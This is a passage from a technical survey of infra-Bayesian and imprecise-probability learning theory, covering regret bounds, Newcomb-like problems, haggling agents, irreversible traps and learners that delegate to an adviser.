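The coefficient is the value of a hypothetical game between the learner and an adversary. The learner chooses a probability for each action. The adversary then gives the hypotheses weights that add up to at most 1, to maximise the learner's shortfall. The shortfall for a hypothesis is its maximin value minus the reward that the learner's estimate predicts. The weighted average of the hypotheses' squared distances from the estimate must stay below ε², which stops the adversary from favouring hypotheses that the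 learner's actions would quickly expose. The coefficient at level ε is the smallest shortfall the learner can ensure.

Suppose the robot's estimate for the corridor is now 0.65, so the lift looks better. If people are in fact obliging, the robot loses 0.1 per round by taking the lift and will never find out. Taking the corridor in a share q of rounds costs 0.05q according to the estimate. It also raises the average squared distance to the obliging hypothesis to 0.0143q, which limits that hypothesis's weight to ε²/(0.0143q). The total shortfall is then

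0.05q + 0.1 · ε²/(0.0143q).

With ε = 0.01, the shortfall is smallest, at about 0.012, when the robot takes the corridor about 12% of the time. If ε is ten times smaller, that percentage and the smallest shortfall are also ten times smaller.

### An estimate from a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm imitates a prediction market and uses the market's odds as the learner's estimate. It can't use Bayes' rule, because a hypothesis with a credal set doesn't give each outcome a single probability. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who starts with some wealth and bets against the odds whenever they fall outside the hypothesis's credal set. If the hypothesis is true, these bets make money on average. But the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, and no bettor can have more than that total. The odds therefore can't stay far outside the credal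 sets of a true hypothesis for long.

With n hypotheses, the expected squared distances from the odds to any true hypothesis add up to at most ln(2n/δ) over the whole game, except with probability δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the total is at most about 12.2, regardless of the number of rounds. The bound is close to the one for an ordinary Bayesian learner.

An estimate can be accurate in this sense and still be too high. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a true hypothesis that some action yields a reward of at least 0.7. If the action really yields 0.8 and the estimate is always 0.9, the estimate never conflicts with the hypothesis but is always too high. They therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who always bets that rewards will be lower than the odds imply. If the odds kept overestimating rewards, this bettor would grow rich, so the total overestimate grows at most in proportion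 to √T. For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, it is at most about 470, or 0.047 per round.

In each round, the learner takes the market's odds as its estimate, solves the game on paper, and draws an action from the resulting probabilities. If β is the bound on the total squared distance and α the bound on the total overestimate, its regret is at most

2T · (coefficient at ε = √(β/T)) + α + 2Tδ.

### Which classes are learnable?

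Appel and Kosoy call a hypothesis class learnable if some algorithm keeps regret over T rounds to order T^p for a fixed p below 1, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. This property, *power-law learnability*, implies that average regret per round falls at least as fast as some power of T. With p = 0.9, reducing the average tenfold takes 10 billion times as many rounds, so a learnable class may still be impractical to learn.

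The table compares the upper and lower bounds on regret for three rates at which the coefficient might shrink. It omits the regret due to estimation and logarithmic factors.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The upper and lower bounds don't match, and Foster and co-authors have a much tighter lower bound for ordinary hypotheses. But the bounds are close enough to determine which classes are learnable. The algorithm above learns the class if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class.

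### Traffic lights and linear constraints

Kosoy's main example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day to reduce waiting times. In a simplified version, residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The average number of leisure trips is stable, but the split between the two roads depends on the weather, the films and the light settings, which drivers know before they set out. A hypothesis fixes the average total but leaves the split unspecified, so it would still be true if all the drivers switched roads when a green light got one second shorter.

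This is an *imprecise linear bandit*, also called a robust linear bandit. A list of Z numbers describes each hypothesis. Together with the chosen action, these numbers give W linear equations that the distribution of outcomes must satisfy, and nature can choose any distribution that satisfies them. There can be infinitely many actions, and outcomes need not vary smoothly between them.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the one with the highest maximin value and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the results can shrink the list substantially. Kosoy first analysed this problem in a master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Up to logarithmic factors, the bound there was of order

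Z² · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(WT).

Appel and Kosoy reduce Z² to Z, which matches the dependence on dimension for ordinary linear bandits.

The other two quantities have no counterpart in the ordinary theory. R acts like a condition number, which measures how much a calculation magnifies small errors. The "sine" measures the angle at which a hypothesis's equations meet the edge of the space of all distributions. If the angle is small, a slight error in the estimated equations can greatly change which distributions they allow. Kosoy's thesis proves that no power-law bound can leave out either quantity.

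Another of Kosoy's examples shows how large these bounds are. A doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month. Two symptoms respond to treatment in a way that depends on a few unknown numbers, while a third is unpredictable and may depend on the patient's whole history. Here Z is 10, W is 5, the sine is 1 and R is at most 12. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and we ignore constants and logarithms, the improved bound is about 537√T. Regret over T months can't exceed T anyway, so the bound is informative only after about 288,000 months. This is a worst-case bound, and the algorithm may do much better on a real patient, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

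Equations also leave out some natural hypotheses, such as the inequality "people step aside at least 80% of the time." Kosoy reports that simple examples with inequalities often have poor regret bounds when the reward is the only feedback. The market method covers any finite class of hypotheses, including the two about the corridor, but the learner's regret still depends on how fast the coefficient shrinks.

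### Tasks with several steps

Most of a robot's tasks take several steps, and its position changes along the way. A *robust Markov decision process* assigns each state and action a credal set over the next state and the reward. If a round is a whole episode and an action is a complete policy for that episode, the process is another case of Appel and Kosoy's framework.

Tian and colleagues had already studied an equivalent problem, a Markov game against opponents whose moves the learner can't observe. Ignoring logarithms, their algorithm has regret of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3) after T episodes with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, once T is large enough. The bound doesn't depend on how many opponents there are or how many actions they have. Appel and Kosoy obtain a bound of order H√(S³AT), also ignoring logarithms. Part of their proof replaces each hypothesis with a simpler one that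 covers only one recommended action in each state and gives only a lower limit on what follows from that action.

The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. The older bound has two factors of H, one of them because Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, whereas Appel and Kosoy in effect limit the expected total for the episode to 1. With rewards on the same scale, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is about 2.6 billion episodes for 20 states and two actions. In the same example, with 10 steps per episode, the older bound becomes informative after about 40,000 episodes and the new one after about 1.6 million.

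The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient, unlike that of Tian and colleagues. It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a √T rate here. Such an algorithm exists for learners that can see the opponent's actions, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural for their purpose. For example, a robot sees that a person blocked the corridor but not what else the person might have decided to do. The older method is still the better choice in most cases for a designer who needs a working program.

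### Predictions that name several answers

Some learners only have to predict what others will do. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2026) studies a learner that may predict several possible outcomes at once. One of her examples is a car whose motion obeys physics but whose driver could do anything. A car at rest may stay still or pull away, but it can't reach 100 km/h within a second. A hypothesis gives the set of possible outcomes in each situation, without probabilities.

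A prediction is correct if it includes what happened and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Leaving out what happened is an overconfidence mistake, and including something impossible is an underconfidence mistake. The learner notices the first kind but not necessarily the second, since an outcome that hasn't occurred may still be possible.

Suppose a learner watches cars waiting at numbered junctions. Drivers may wait or pull out at every junction except one, where a barrier makes pulling out impossible. The learner doesn't know which junction has the barrier. If every driver at junction 7 has waited so far, either the barrier is there or the drivers have chosen to wait. If the barrier is there, a learner that keeps predicting "wait or pull out" makes a mistake every time. If the learner predicts only "wait" and the barrier is elsewhere, the next driver can pull out and prove the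 prediction wrong.

With 100 junctions and 10,000 rounds, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make 99 mistakes. The adversary shows cars waiting at one junction until the learner predicts only "wait", then has a car pull out and moves to the next junction. If the learner still hasn't predicted only "wait" after 100 rounds at one junction, the barrier turns out to be there, and all 100 predictions were wrong. A learner can keep its mistakes below 200 by predicting both outcomes at a junction until it has seen 100 cars wait there and none pull out. The number of mistakes thus grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

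Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, every hypothesis class has one of three rates, depending on two dimensions of the class. The *Littlestone dimension*, L, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force when the learner sees the whole correct set after each prediction. The *ambiguous Littlestone dimension*, AL, is the corresponding number when the learner sees only the outcome.

| L | AL | Mistakes in N rounds |
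|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | at most a constant |
| finite | infinite | about √N |
| infinite | infinite | proportional to N |

With infinitely many junctions, the barrier example is in the middle row. L is 1, because seeing the correct set at the barrier once reveals everything, while AL is infinite. The worst row includes the class of all possible hypotheses about infinitely many situations, where experience in one situation gives no information about the next.

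The ordinary theory has only the first and last rates, and vague hypotheses are harder to learn even when there are finitely many. According to an earlier version, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), AL can be as high as the number of hypotheses minus one, whereas L is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number. For 1,000 hypotheses, the limits are 999 and 9. The results also assume that the class contains a true hypothesis. Kosoy's early attempts to drop this assumption suggest that the standard methods don't work without it.

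### When people know how the robot works

The regret bounds in Appel and Kosoy's framework still hold when people model the robot, as long as people's behavior stays within the credal set. The definition of regret already uses the worst environment for the given learner, so people may read the robot's program, predict its next move, hold grudges and coordinate with one another. If the obliging hypothesis is true, the robot still averages nearly 0.8 in the long run.

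The maximin value can be much lower than what the robot could earn from people who would respond well to it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the maximin choice because it guarantees 5 and one-boxing guarantees nothing, yet a policy of always one-boxing would earn 10. A credal set for each action can't express that the prediction depends on the policy, but infra-Bayesian agents can use hypotheses that do.

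A designer can recover part of the loss by choosing longer rounds. Against tit-for-tat, the maximin choice in a single round is to defect, which guarantees a payoff of 0.2. If a round in the theory is a block of ten moves, cooperating guarantees 0.54 per move, so a learner with low maximin regret must average at least about 0.54.

The guarantee for a hypothesis no longer holds if people's behavior falls outside its credal sets. Suppose people in the corridor are obliging for 500 rounds, and the robot delivers 450 parcels on time. They then learn that the robot always stops for them, and they step aside only 30% of the time in the next 500 rounds. The obliging hypothesis is now false, so its guarantee of 800 deliveries no longer applies, even to the first 500 rounds.

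The robot is better off if its class also contains a cautious hypothesis that allows any probability from 0.2 to 1 in the corridor. This hypothesis is true throughout and guarantees about 700 deliveries, because the robot can use the lift. But the robot makes 450 deliveries in the first half, so it can meet the guarantee with only 250 in the second, when the lift alone would have given it 350. The theorem therefore does not rule out people winning the robot's trust and then making it lose everything it gained from trusting them.

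Appel and Kosoy's algorithm drops a hypothesis once its total distance from the estimates exceeds a limit, and the total never falls. A few unusual days could therefore permanently eliminate the hypothesis that people step aside, even if they later go back to doing so. The theorem's guarantee applies only if some hypothesis in the class is true.

Wider sets make departures less likely but weaken the guarantee. Lowering the bottom of the obliging range from 0.8 to 0.75 would lower the guarantee by 0.05 per round. Width matters most for ranges based on past behaviour, because people may behave differently once they learn how the robot treats them. Physical limits, such as how fast a car can accelerate, hold regardless of what the driver knows about the learner.

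## An infra-Bayesian agent facing predictors and hidden risks

A learner that plans for the worst distribution in a credal set has two weaknesses. It may abandon a good plan partway through because of an observation that the plan already allowed for. It also can't express that a predictor has read its policy. Infra-Bayesianism extends credal sets to deal with both problems. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, presented the theory in 2020. (Diffractor is the pen name of Alexander Appel, and Vanessa is Vanessa Kosoy.)

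### How an observation can upset a plan

In their example, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no basis for assigning them probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. In the COPY environment, the agent earns 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows tails, it earns 0.5 whatever the agent says. If the coin shows heads, the agent earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

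When the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. The table shows the two remaining plans' expected reward before the toss.

| Plan if the coin shows heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent therefore plans to say "tails" whatever happens. Suppose the coin then shows heads, and the agent updates each environment separately and forgets the other side of the coin. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Either answer earns 0 in the worst case, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan. Kosoy told Filan in an AXRP interview that the best plan often hedges between branches, and that this way of updating ignores the other branches.

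### Keeping the value of the other branch

Infra-Bayesianism adds two numbers to each probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. Together they form an *a-measure*, which values a reward function f at

λ·E[f] + b,

where the expectation is taken under μ. An *infradistribution* is a set of a-measures, and its *lower expectation* is the lowest value that any of them gives. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, this is the worst case over an ordinary credal set.

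After an observation, the agent removes the ruled-out histories from each distribution and adds the expected reward from those histories to the offset. In the example, half of each distribution remains after heads. The offset is 0.5 for COPY, where the agent would have earned 1 after tails, and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, where it would have earned 0.5. Saying "heads" is now worth ½·1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and ½·0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. These values match the table, so the agent still says "tails".

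Finally, the agent rescales the values so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Here it subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5, which doesn't change the ranking.

Unlike Bayes' rule, this update depends on what the agent wants and what it would have done. If the agent would have said "heads" after tails, the offsets would be 0 and 0.25. The worst case would then be 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so the advice would be reversed. With only one a-measure, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so the agent chooses as a Bayesian would.

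An agent can also have several hypotheses, each an infradistribution with a prior weight. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages these worst cases by weight.

### Making wrong predictions impossible

Diffractor and Vanessa represent predictors with the Nirvana trick. The hypothesis includes one environment for each prediction the predictor might have made, and a fictional rule that the agent receives infinite reward if it proves the prediction wrong. The table shows this trick applied to Newcomb's problem, with 10 or nothing in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent box.

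| Agent's choice | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | infinite | 10 |
| Two-box | infinite | 1 | 1 |

An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the prediction will be right, and one-boxes. If the predictor is reliable, the agent never sees anything that contradicts the fictional rule. Kosoy told Filan that the rule began as an ad hoc fix. A later version treats a wrong prediction as an impossible event, which the theory represents with an empty set of possible outcomes. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the agent makes the same choices.

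The update matters when the agent has to act after learning something. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if he expects that it would have paid after heads. An infra-Bayesian agent pays after seeing heads, even though paying then looks like a pure loss. If the predictor expected it to pay, the offset is $500,000, and paying is worth $499,950 in total. If he expected it to refuse, the offset is zero and refusing is worth nothing. The other two combinations of prediction and action prove him wrong, so they are never the worst case.

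The infinite reward works only if the agent's policy is deterministic. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between one box and two would have an even chance of refuting either prediction, so its expected reward would be infinite in both environments. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore treat a random number generator as part of the environment, so it may be biased or readable by others.

Some critics say the trick only gives back the answer the modeller built in, since the modeller could just delete the cases where the prediction is wrong. Kosoy replies that the interesting question is what an agent learns when it isn't told how the game works. Value-based learners can fail to find the best policy in repeated Newcomb-like games. She told Filan that an infra-Bayesian agent's payoff will converge to that of the best policy if its prior includes the relevant hypothesis and the problem is *pseudocausal*.

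### What pseudocausality excludes

A problem is pseudocausal if nothing that happens depends on what the agent would do in a situation of probability zero. Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal because each side of the coin has probability ½, but some versions of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes are not.

Suppose the agent can see whether the large prize is in its box before it chooses. The predictor puts the prize in if he expects the agent to take only that box when it sees the prize. If he wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, he leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't prove him wrong. This environment remains a possible worst case, where the agent gets at most 1 regardless of what it would have done with a full box.

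The table shows the worst-case reward for three versions, assuming the agent acts as well as it can in the situation the prediction doesn't cover.

| The prediction concerns the choice on seeing | If the agent would one-box there | If the agent would two-box there |
|---|---|---|
| a full box | 1 | 1 |
| a full box, which appears by chance at least 1% of the time | 10 | 1.1 |
| an empty box | 11 | 1 |

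In the second row, a wrong prediction has at least a 1% chance of being exposed. Even a 1% chance of an infinite reward makes the expected reward infinite, so the worst case never involves a wrong prediction. In the third row, an agent that would one-box on seeing an empty box would refute any prediction that it would two-box. The predictor therefore has to show the agent a full box, and the agent takes both boxes.

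The agent can create the necessary noise itself by occasionally taking an action it didn't intend. Kosoy told Filan that this works, with a small loss, but seems "a little hacky". She has since leaned towards accepting pseudocausality as a condition that fair problems should meet. That seems reasonable, because a learner has to discard a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, so it can't also be bound by that hypothesis's plan for that event. Real predictors also make enough mistakes that probabilities of exactly zero should be rare. But if a full box appeared by chance only once in a million rounds, a learner might need a very long time to discover that its choice there matters.

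### The first working agent

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds. The program stores only the corners of each infradistribution, because the worst case always occurs at a corner and the update never creates new corners. In each round, it computes the lower expectation of every policy on a grid, picks the best policy and draws an action from it. When given a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

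Their version of Newcomb's problem has the payoffs used above, 10 and 1, but the predictor can be wrong. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, he predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent gets the 10 whenever he predicts one-boxing, and the 1 whenever it two-boxes, so its expected reward is

10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

The reward changes by 10(2α − 1) − 1 = 20α − 11 per unit increase in p. This is zero at α = 0.55, where every policy earns 5.5. The agent should always one-box above that accuracy and always two-box below it. The implemented agent did so consistently.

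This is a test of planning. The agent had the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and its beliefs never changed. Since nothing was unknown, the worst-case rule did not affect its choices, and any program that maximised the same formula over p would have made the same ones. Bell and colleagues' learners had the harder task of discovering the payoffs by playing.

### A bandit with a hidden trap

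Another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments does involve learning. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms without knowing which yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a safe world these rewards are the only payoffs, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run lasted 100 rounds.

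The infra-Bayesian agent gives each order of the arms a probability of ½ but does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents assign one that is either correct or badly wrong. Regret is measured against a policy chosen with knowledge of the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
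| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.60 | 144.00 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.60 | 144.00 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.60 | 960.00 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.80 | 124.80 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.20 | 950.40 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.60 | 40.00 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.40 | 4.80 |
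| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.60 | 6.82 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior. Each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to expected regret, so their median regret of 9.60 corresponds to a single pull. The greedy Bayesian whose prior gave risk a low probability pulled the trapped arm about 64 times in the median run, which is roughly the number expected if it kept pulling until its first catastrophe.

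In mostly safe worlds, the agent did worse than it would have by choosing at random. The better arm gives 0.4 more reward per round, so a regret of 39.60 means that the agent took the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Random choice would have given a regret of only 20. The agent quickly learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap. The worse arm gives the same reward in both kinds of world, so the agent never found out that its world was safe. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent also avoided the evidence that would have corrected it.

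Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how common risky worlds are. Avoiding the better arm loses 0.4 per round in a safe world and gains 9.6 in a risky one, so it does better on average if more than 4% of worlds are risky. A designer who can tell that the share is well above or below 4% doesn't need the worst-case rule. The rule is useful to a designer who can't tell and fears a catastrophe more than a steady loss.

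In a safe world, this loss never ends, so regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are linear, and they leave large hypothesis classes, continuous states and multi-step tasks for later work.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The trap bandit illustrates the most common objection to infra-Bayesianism. Almost any action could end in disaster, so an agent that always considers the worst might never do anything useful. Kosoy replies that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and still has a prior over hypotheses. A hypothesis that predicts the same disaster whatever the agent does adds the same amount to the value of every option, so it doesn't affect the choice.

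Suppose a meteor may be about to hit. If it doesn't, working is worth 1 and saying goodbye to one's family is worth 0.5. If it does, working is worth 0 and saying goodbye is worth 0.1. An agent that gives the meteor a weight of 5% values working at 0.95 and saying goodbye at 0.48, so it works. An agent with pure Knightian uncertainty about the meteor compares the worst cases, 0 for working and 0.1 for saying goodbye, so it says goodbye.

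The designer therefore has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities, and this choice can matter more than the theory. If the infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit had given risk a weight of 1%, it would have been the same as the greedy Bayesian. In another test by Aryal and colleagues, one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities may change every round. Their agent always takes the second arm, however well the first has paid, because an adversary could be making the first look attractive. They compare it with Bayesians who are certain of one extreme case, but note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. A designer who thought the probabilities might be stable could add that as a second hypothesis, and the agent could then learn from its results.

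Kosoy defends the worst-case rule by arguing that, if the hypothesis class is learnable, the agent will in the long run do at least as well as any true hypothesis guarantees. David Matolcsi studied the theory for three months on a research fellowship. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), he judged the general guarantees provable at the time "pretty weak", though he thought the theory might bring researchers closer to an answer.

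In a less technical review, Matolcsi added that an agent general enough for the real world needs a huge number of hypotheses, which makes learning slow and the prior impossible to compute. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve this. Appel and Kosoy have since partly addressed the complaint about guarantees with regret bounds, but their general algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Counterfactual mugging needs hypotheses with hidden states, and Kosoy said in her reply to the review that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for those.

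Matolcsi also doubts that real AI systems will resemble any ideal agent closely enough for the theory to help. He asks whether understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian optimisation better would have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements. Kosoy guesses that treating real systems as approximations of the ideal will still give useful insights. Neither view has much evidence yet, and one small implementation isn't enough to decide between them.

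Matolcsi's most serious objection concerns an extension called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent's goals refer to the computations that the universe runs. Mathematically, such an agent can't give any computation a negative value, so it would accept the creation of enormous suffering in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy agrees that this is a serious problem. Her best answer so far is that the universe is probably finite, so suffering would take up space that the agent could use for something it values. Matolcsi finds this too weak to rely on, since an agent might still tolerate suffering that helped it expand faster.

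### Haggling between infra-Bayesian agents

When two learners model each other, infra-Bayesian agents may have an advantage over Bayesians with a reflective oracle, because infra-Bayesian agents don't need to share anything in advance. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), a post that develops an idea of Kosoy's, argues informally that two such agents will often reach a *Pareto-efficient* outcome in a repeated game, meaning one that can't be improved for either agent without making it worse for the other.

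Each agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the other. Each hypothesis lists the replies that are possible in each situation, without giving probabilities. The agent takes the unrefuted hypotheses with the highest promised payoff and draws one at random according to its prior. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until experience refutes it, then draws again. One hypothesis allows every reply, so at least one always remains.

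The post proves that a sufficiently patient agent earns at least about as much as any true hypothesis on its list guarantees. A true hypothesis is never refuted, so the agent never moves on to one that guarantees less. While a false hypothesis has not been refuted, the agent earns roughly what that hypothesis would guarantee if it were true, apart from a limited loss. The list is finite, so these losses become negligible in a long game.

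In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used for tit-for-tat, each agent first tries the hypothesis that the other will cooperate while it defects, which would give it 1 per round. Both defect, so both hypotheses fail. Each then tries a slightly less ambitious hypothesis, for example that the other will tolerate defection in half of the rounds, which would give it 0.8. The agents keep lowering their demands until both can be met, for instance at 0.6 each.

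The agents also have to start cooperating at the same time. The post therefore assumes that they have many "password" hypotheses, each predicting that the other agent will cooperate once the agent has played a particular sequence of moves. If both agents finish their passwords in the same round, both see the cooperation they expected and continue cooperating. The post argues that this will probably happen if there are enough passwords of different lengths.

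An agent with more ambitious hypotheses takes longer to lower its demands, so it may get a better deal. It might defect in a quarter of the rounds while the other always cooperates, which gives it 0.7 and the other 0.45 and is still Pareto-efficient. If the agents' priors are very different, one may fall back on what it can guarantee alone, which in this game leads to mutual defection.

The post states its claims about where play ends as conjectures. Kosoy, who guided the work, wrote in a later review that even a rigorous conjecture was still missing. The hypotheses have no probabilities, so an agent can't learn that its opponent defects at random 10% of the time. Agents may also refute useful passwords by accident before their demands become compatible. With three players, two can settle on a deal too early, even if another outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

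An opponent that understood this procedure could exploit it by refusing to lower its demands. Suppose that, as long as the learner always cooperates, the opponent defects in 60% of rounds and cooperates in the rest. The learner would get 0.24 per round, slightly more than the 0.2 from mutual defection, and the opponent would get 0.84. A haggling learner with no better true hypothesis on its list could settle for 0.24.

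The proof also assumes that the agent can always return to the starting point of any hypothesis, so that testing one never spoils the others. An opponent that never forgives a defection breaks this assumption, and a haggling agent defects on its first move in the prisoner's dilemma.

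## Irreversible mistakes and learners that can ask for help

An opponent that never forgives a defection creates a *trap*. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which regret grows at least in proportion to the length of the game, whatever the learner does next.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) define the opposite property, *recoverability*, in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Suppose the learner follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the reward the learner can expect from then on approaches what it could have expected after following the best policy from the start.

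How far ahead the learner looks matters. After the learner defects, it must cooperate once before tit-for-tat cooperates again. If each round always counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, that lost round is a fixed share of the future's value, so even tit-for-tat fails the test. If the learner looks further ahead as the game goes on, the lost round becomes negligible. Looking further ahead doesn't help against an opponent that never cooperates again after a defection.

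### A test the learner can't undo

In the prisoner's dilemma used for tit-for-tat, suppose the learner faces one of two opponents. The unforgiving one cooperates until the learner first defects, then defects forever. The indulgent one always cooperates. Constant cooperation earns 0.6 per round against either opponent. Constant defection earns 1 per round against the indulgent opponent but, after the first round, only 0.2 per round against the unforgiving one. Both opponents behave identically until the learner defects, so the learner can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently lowers its payoff if the opponent is unforgiving.

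Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds, and let q be the probability that the learner defects at least once in the first half while the opponent is still cooperating. Against the unforgiving opponent, a learner that does so loses 0.4 per round for at least the second half, so the expected regret is at least about 2,000q. Against the indulgent opponent, a learner that cooperates throughout the first half loses 2,000, so the expected regret is at least 2,000(1 − q). For any q, at least one of these bounds is about 1,000 or more, and both grow in proportion to the length of the game. The opponent with unbounded memory that punishes the learner's first action defeats every learner in a similar way.

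A Bayesian learner that gives both opponents positive probability has a grain of truth, but it can still make a permanent mistake. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Cooperating is then worth a weighted average of 0.6 per round. Defecting is worth 1 against the indulgent opponent and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 against the unforgiving one. If the learner gives the unforgiving opponent probability g, defecting has an expected value of 1 − 0.72g, which beats cooperating only if g is below about 56%.

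A learner with g at 60% therefore cooperates in every round and, like Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent, never sees evidence that would change its beliefs. If the opponent is indulgent, the learner loses 0.4 per round forever. A learner with g at 50% defects at once and may fall into the trap, though both learners act optimally given their beliefs.

Thompson sampling does explore. With g at 60%, it draws the indulgent opponent 40% of the time and then defects, so the chance that it is still cooperating after ten draws is 0.6%. If the opponent is unforgiving, the learner ends up in the trap, yet it meets the usual standard for Thompson sampling, which measures a learner's performance only from its current position. In their paper on the method, Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a learner has to explore every trap to meet this standard, in case one contains something valuable. Their proof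 that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret therefore assumes recoverability.

### Handing an action to an adviser

The learner could instead ask someone who already knows what is dangerous. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, it can let an adviser take any action in its place while it watches. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both an environment with finitely many states and how the adviser behaves there. Kosoy assumes that one of these hypotheses is true, that the adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state the adviser takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some ε.

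The learner regularly draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it delegates to the adviser if she would never take that action under at least one of the hypotheses it still considers. Otherwise it acts. This is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still among them, because the learner then only takes actions that the adviser sometimes takes, and she never enters a trap. The learner permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so that very unlikely dangers don't make it delegate forever.

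Suppose the adviser knows which of the two opponents the learner faces. She never defects against the unforgiving one, and defects just over 10% of the time against the indulgent one. When the learner wants to defect, it has to delegate the choice to her, because it can't safely test the opponent itself. If the adviser defects, the opponent must be indulgent. If she cooperates 44 times in a row, a learner that started with even odds assigns less than 1% probability to the indulgent opponent.

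Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the learner's horizon, where each round counts γ times as much as the one before. For large H, total regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is typically of order H^(1/4). For H = 10,000, that would be 1,000 and 10, but the constants are large. The regret per round is at most

C · [N⁶ ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · H^(−1/4),

where N is the number of hypotheses, A the number of actions, t a measure of how costly a recoverable error can be, and C an unspecified constant. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, and t and C both equal to 1, the bound says nothing until H exceeds about 55 million.

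### Asking about unfamiliar situations

A car never meets exactly the same situation twice, so a finite list of states describes driving poorly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes each situation by n numbers and lets the learner compare it with earlier ones. In each round, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The learner never observes its payoff, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet.

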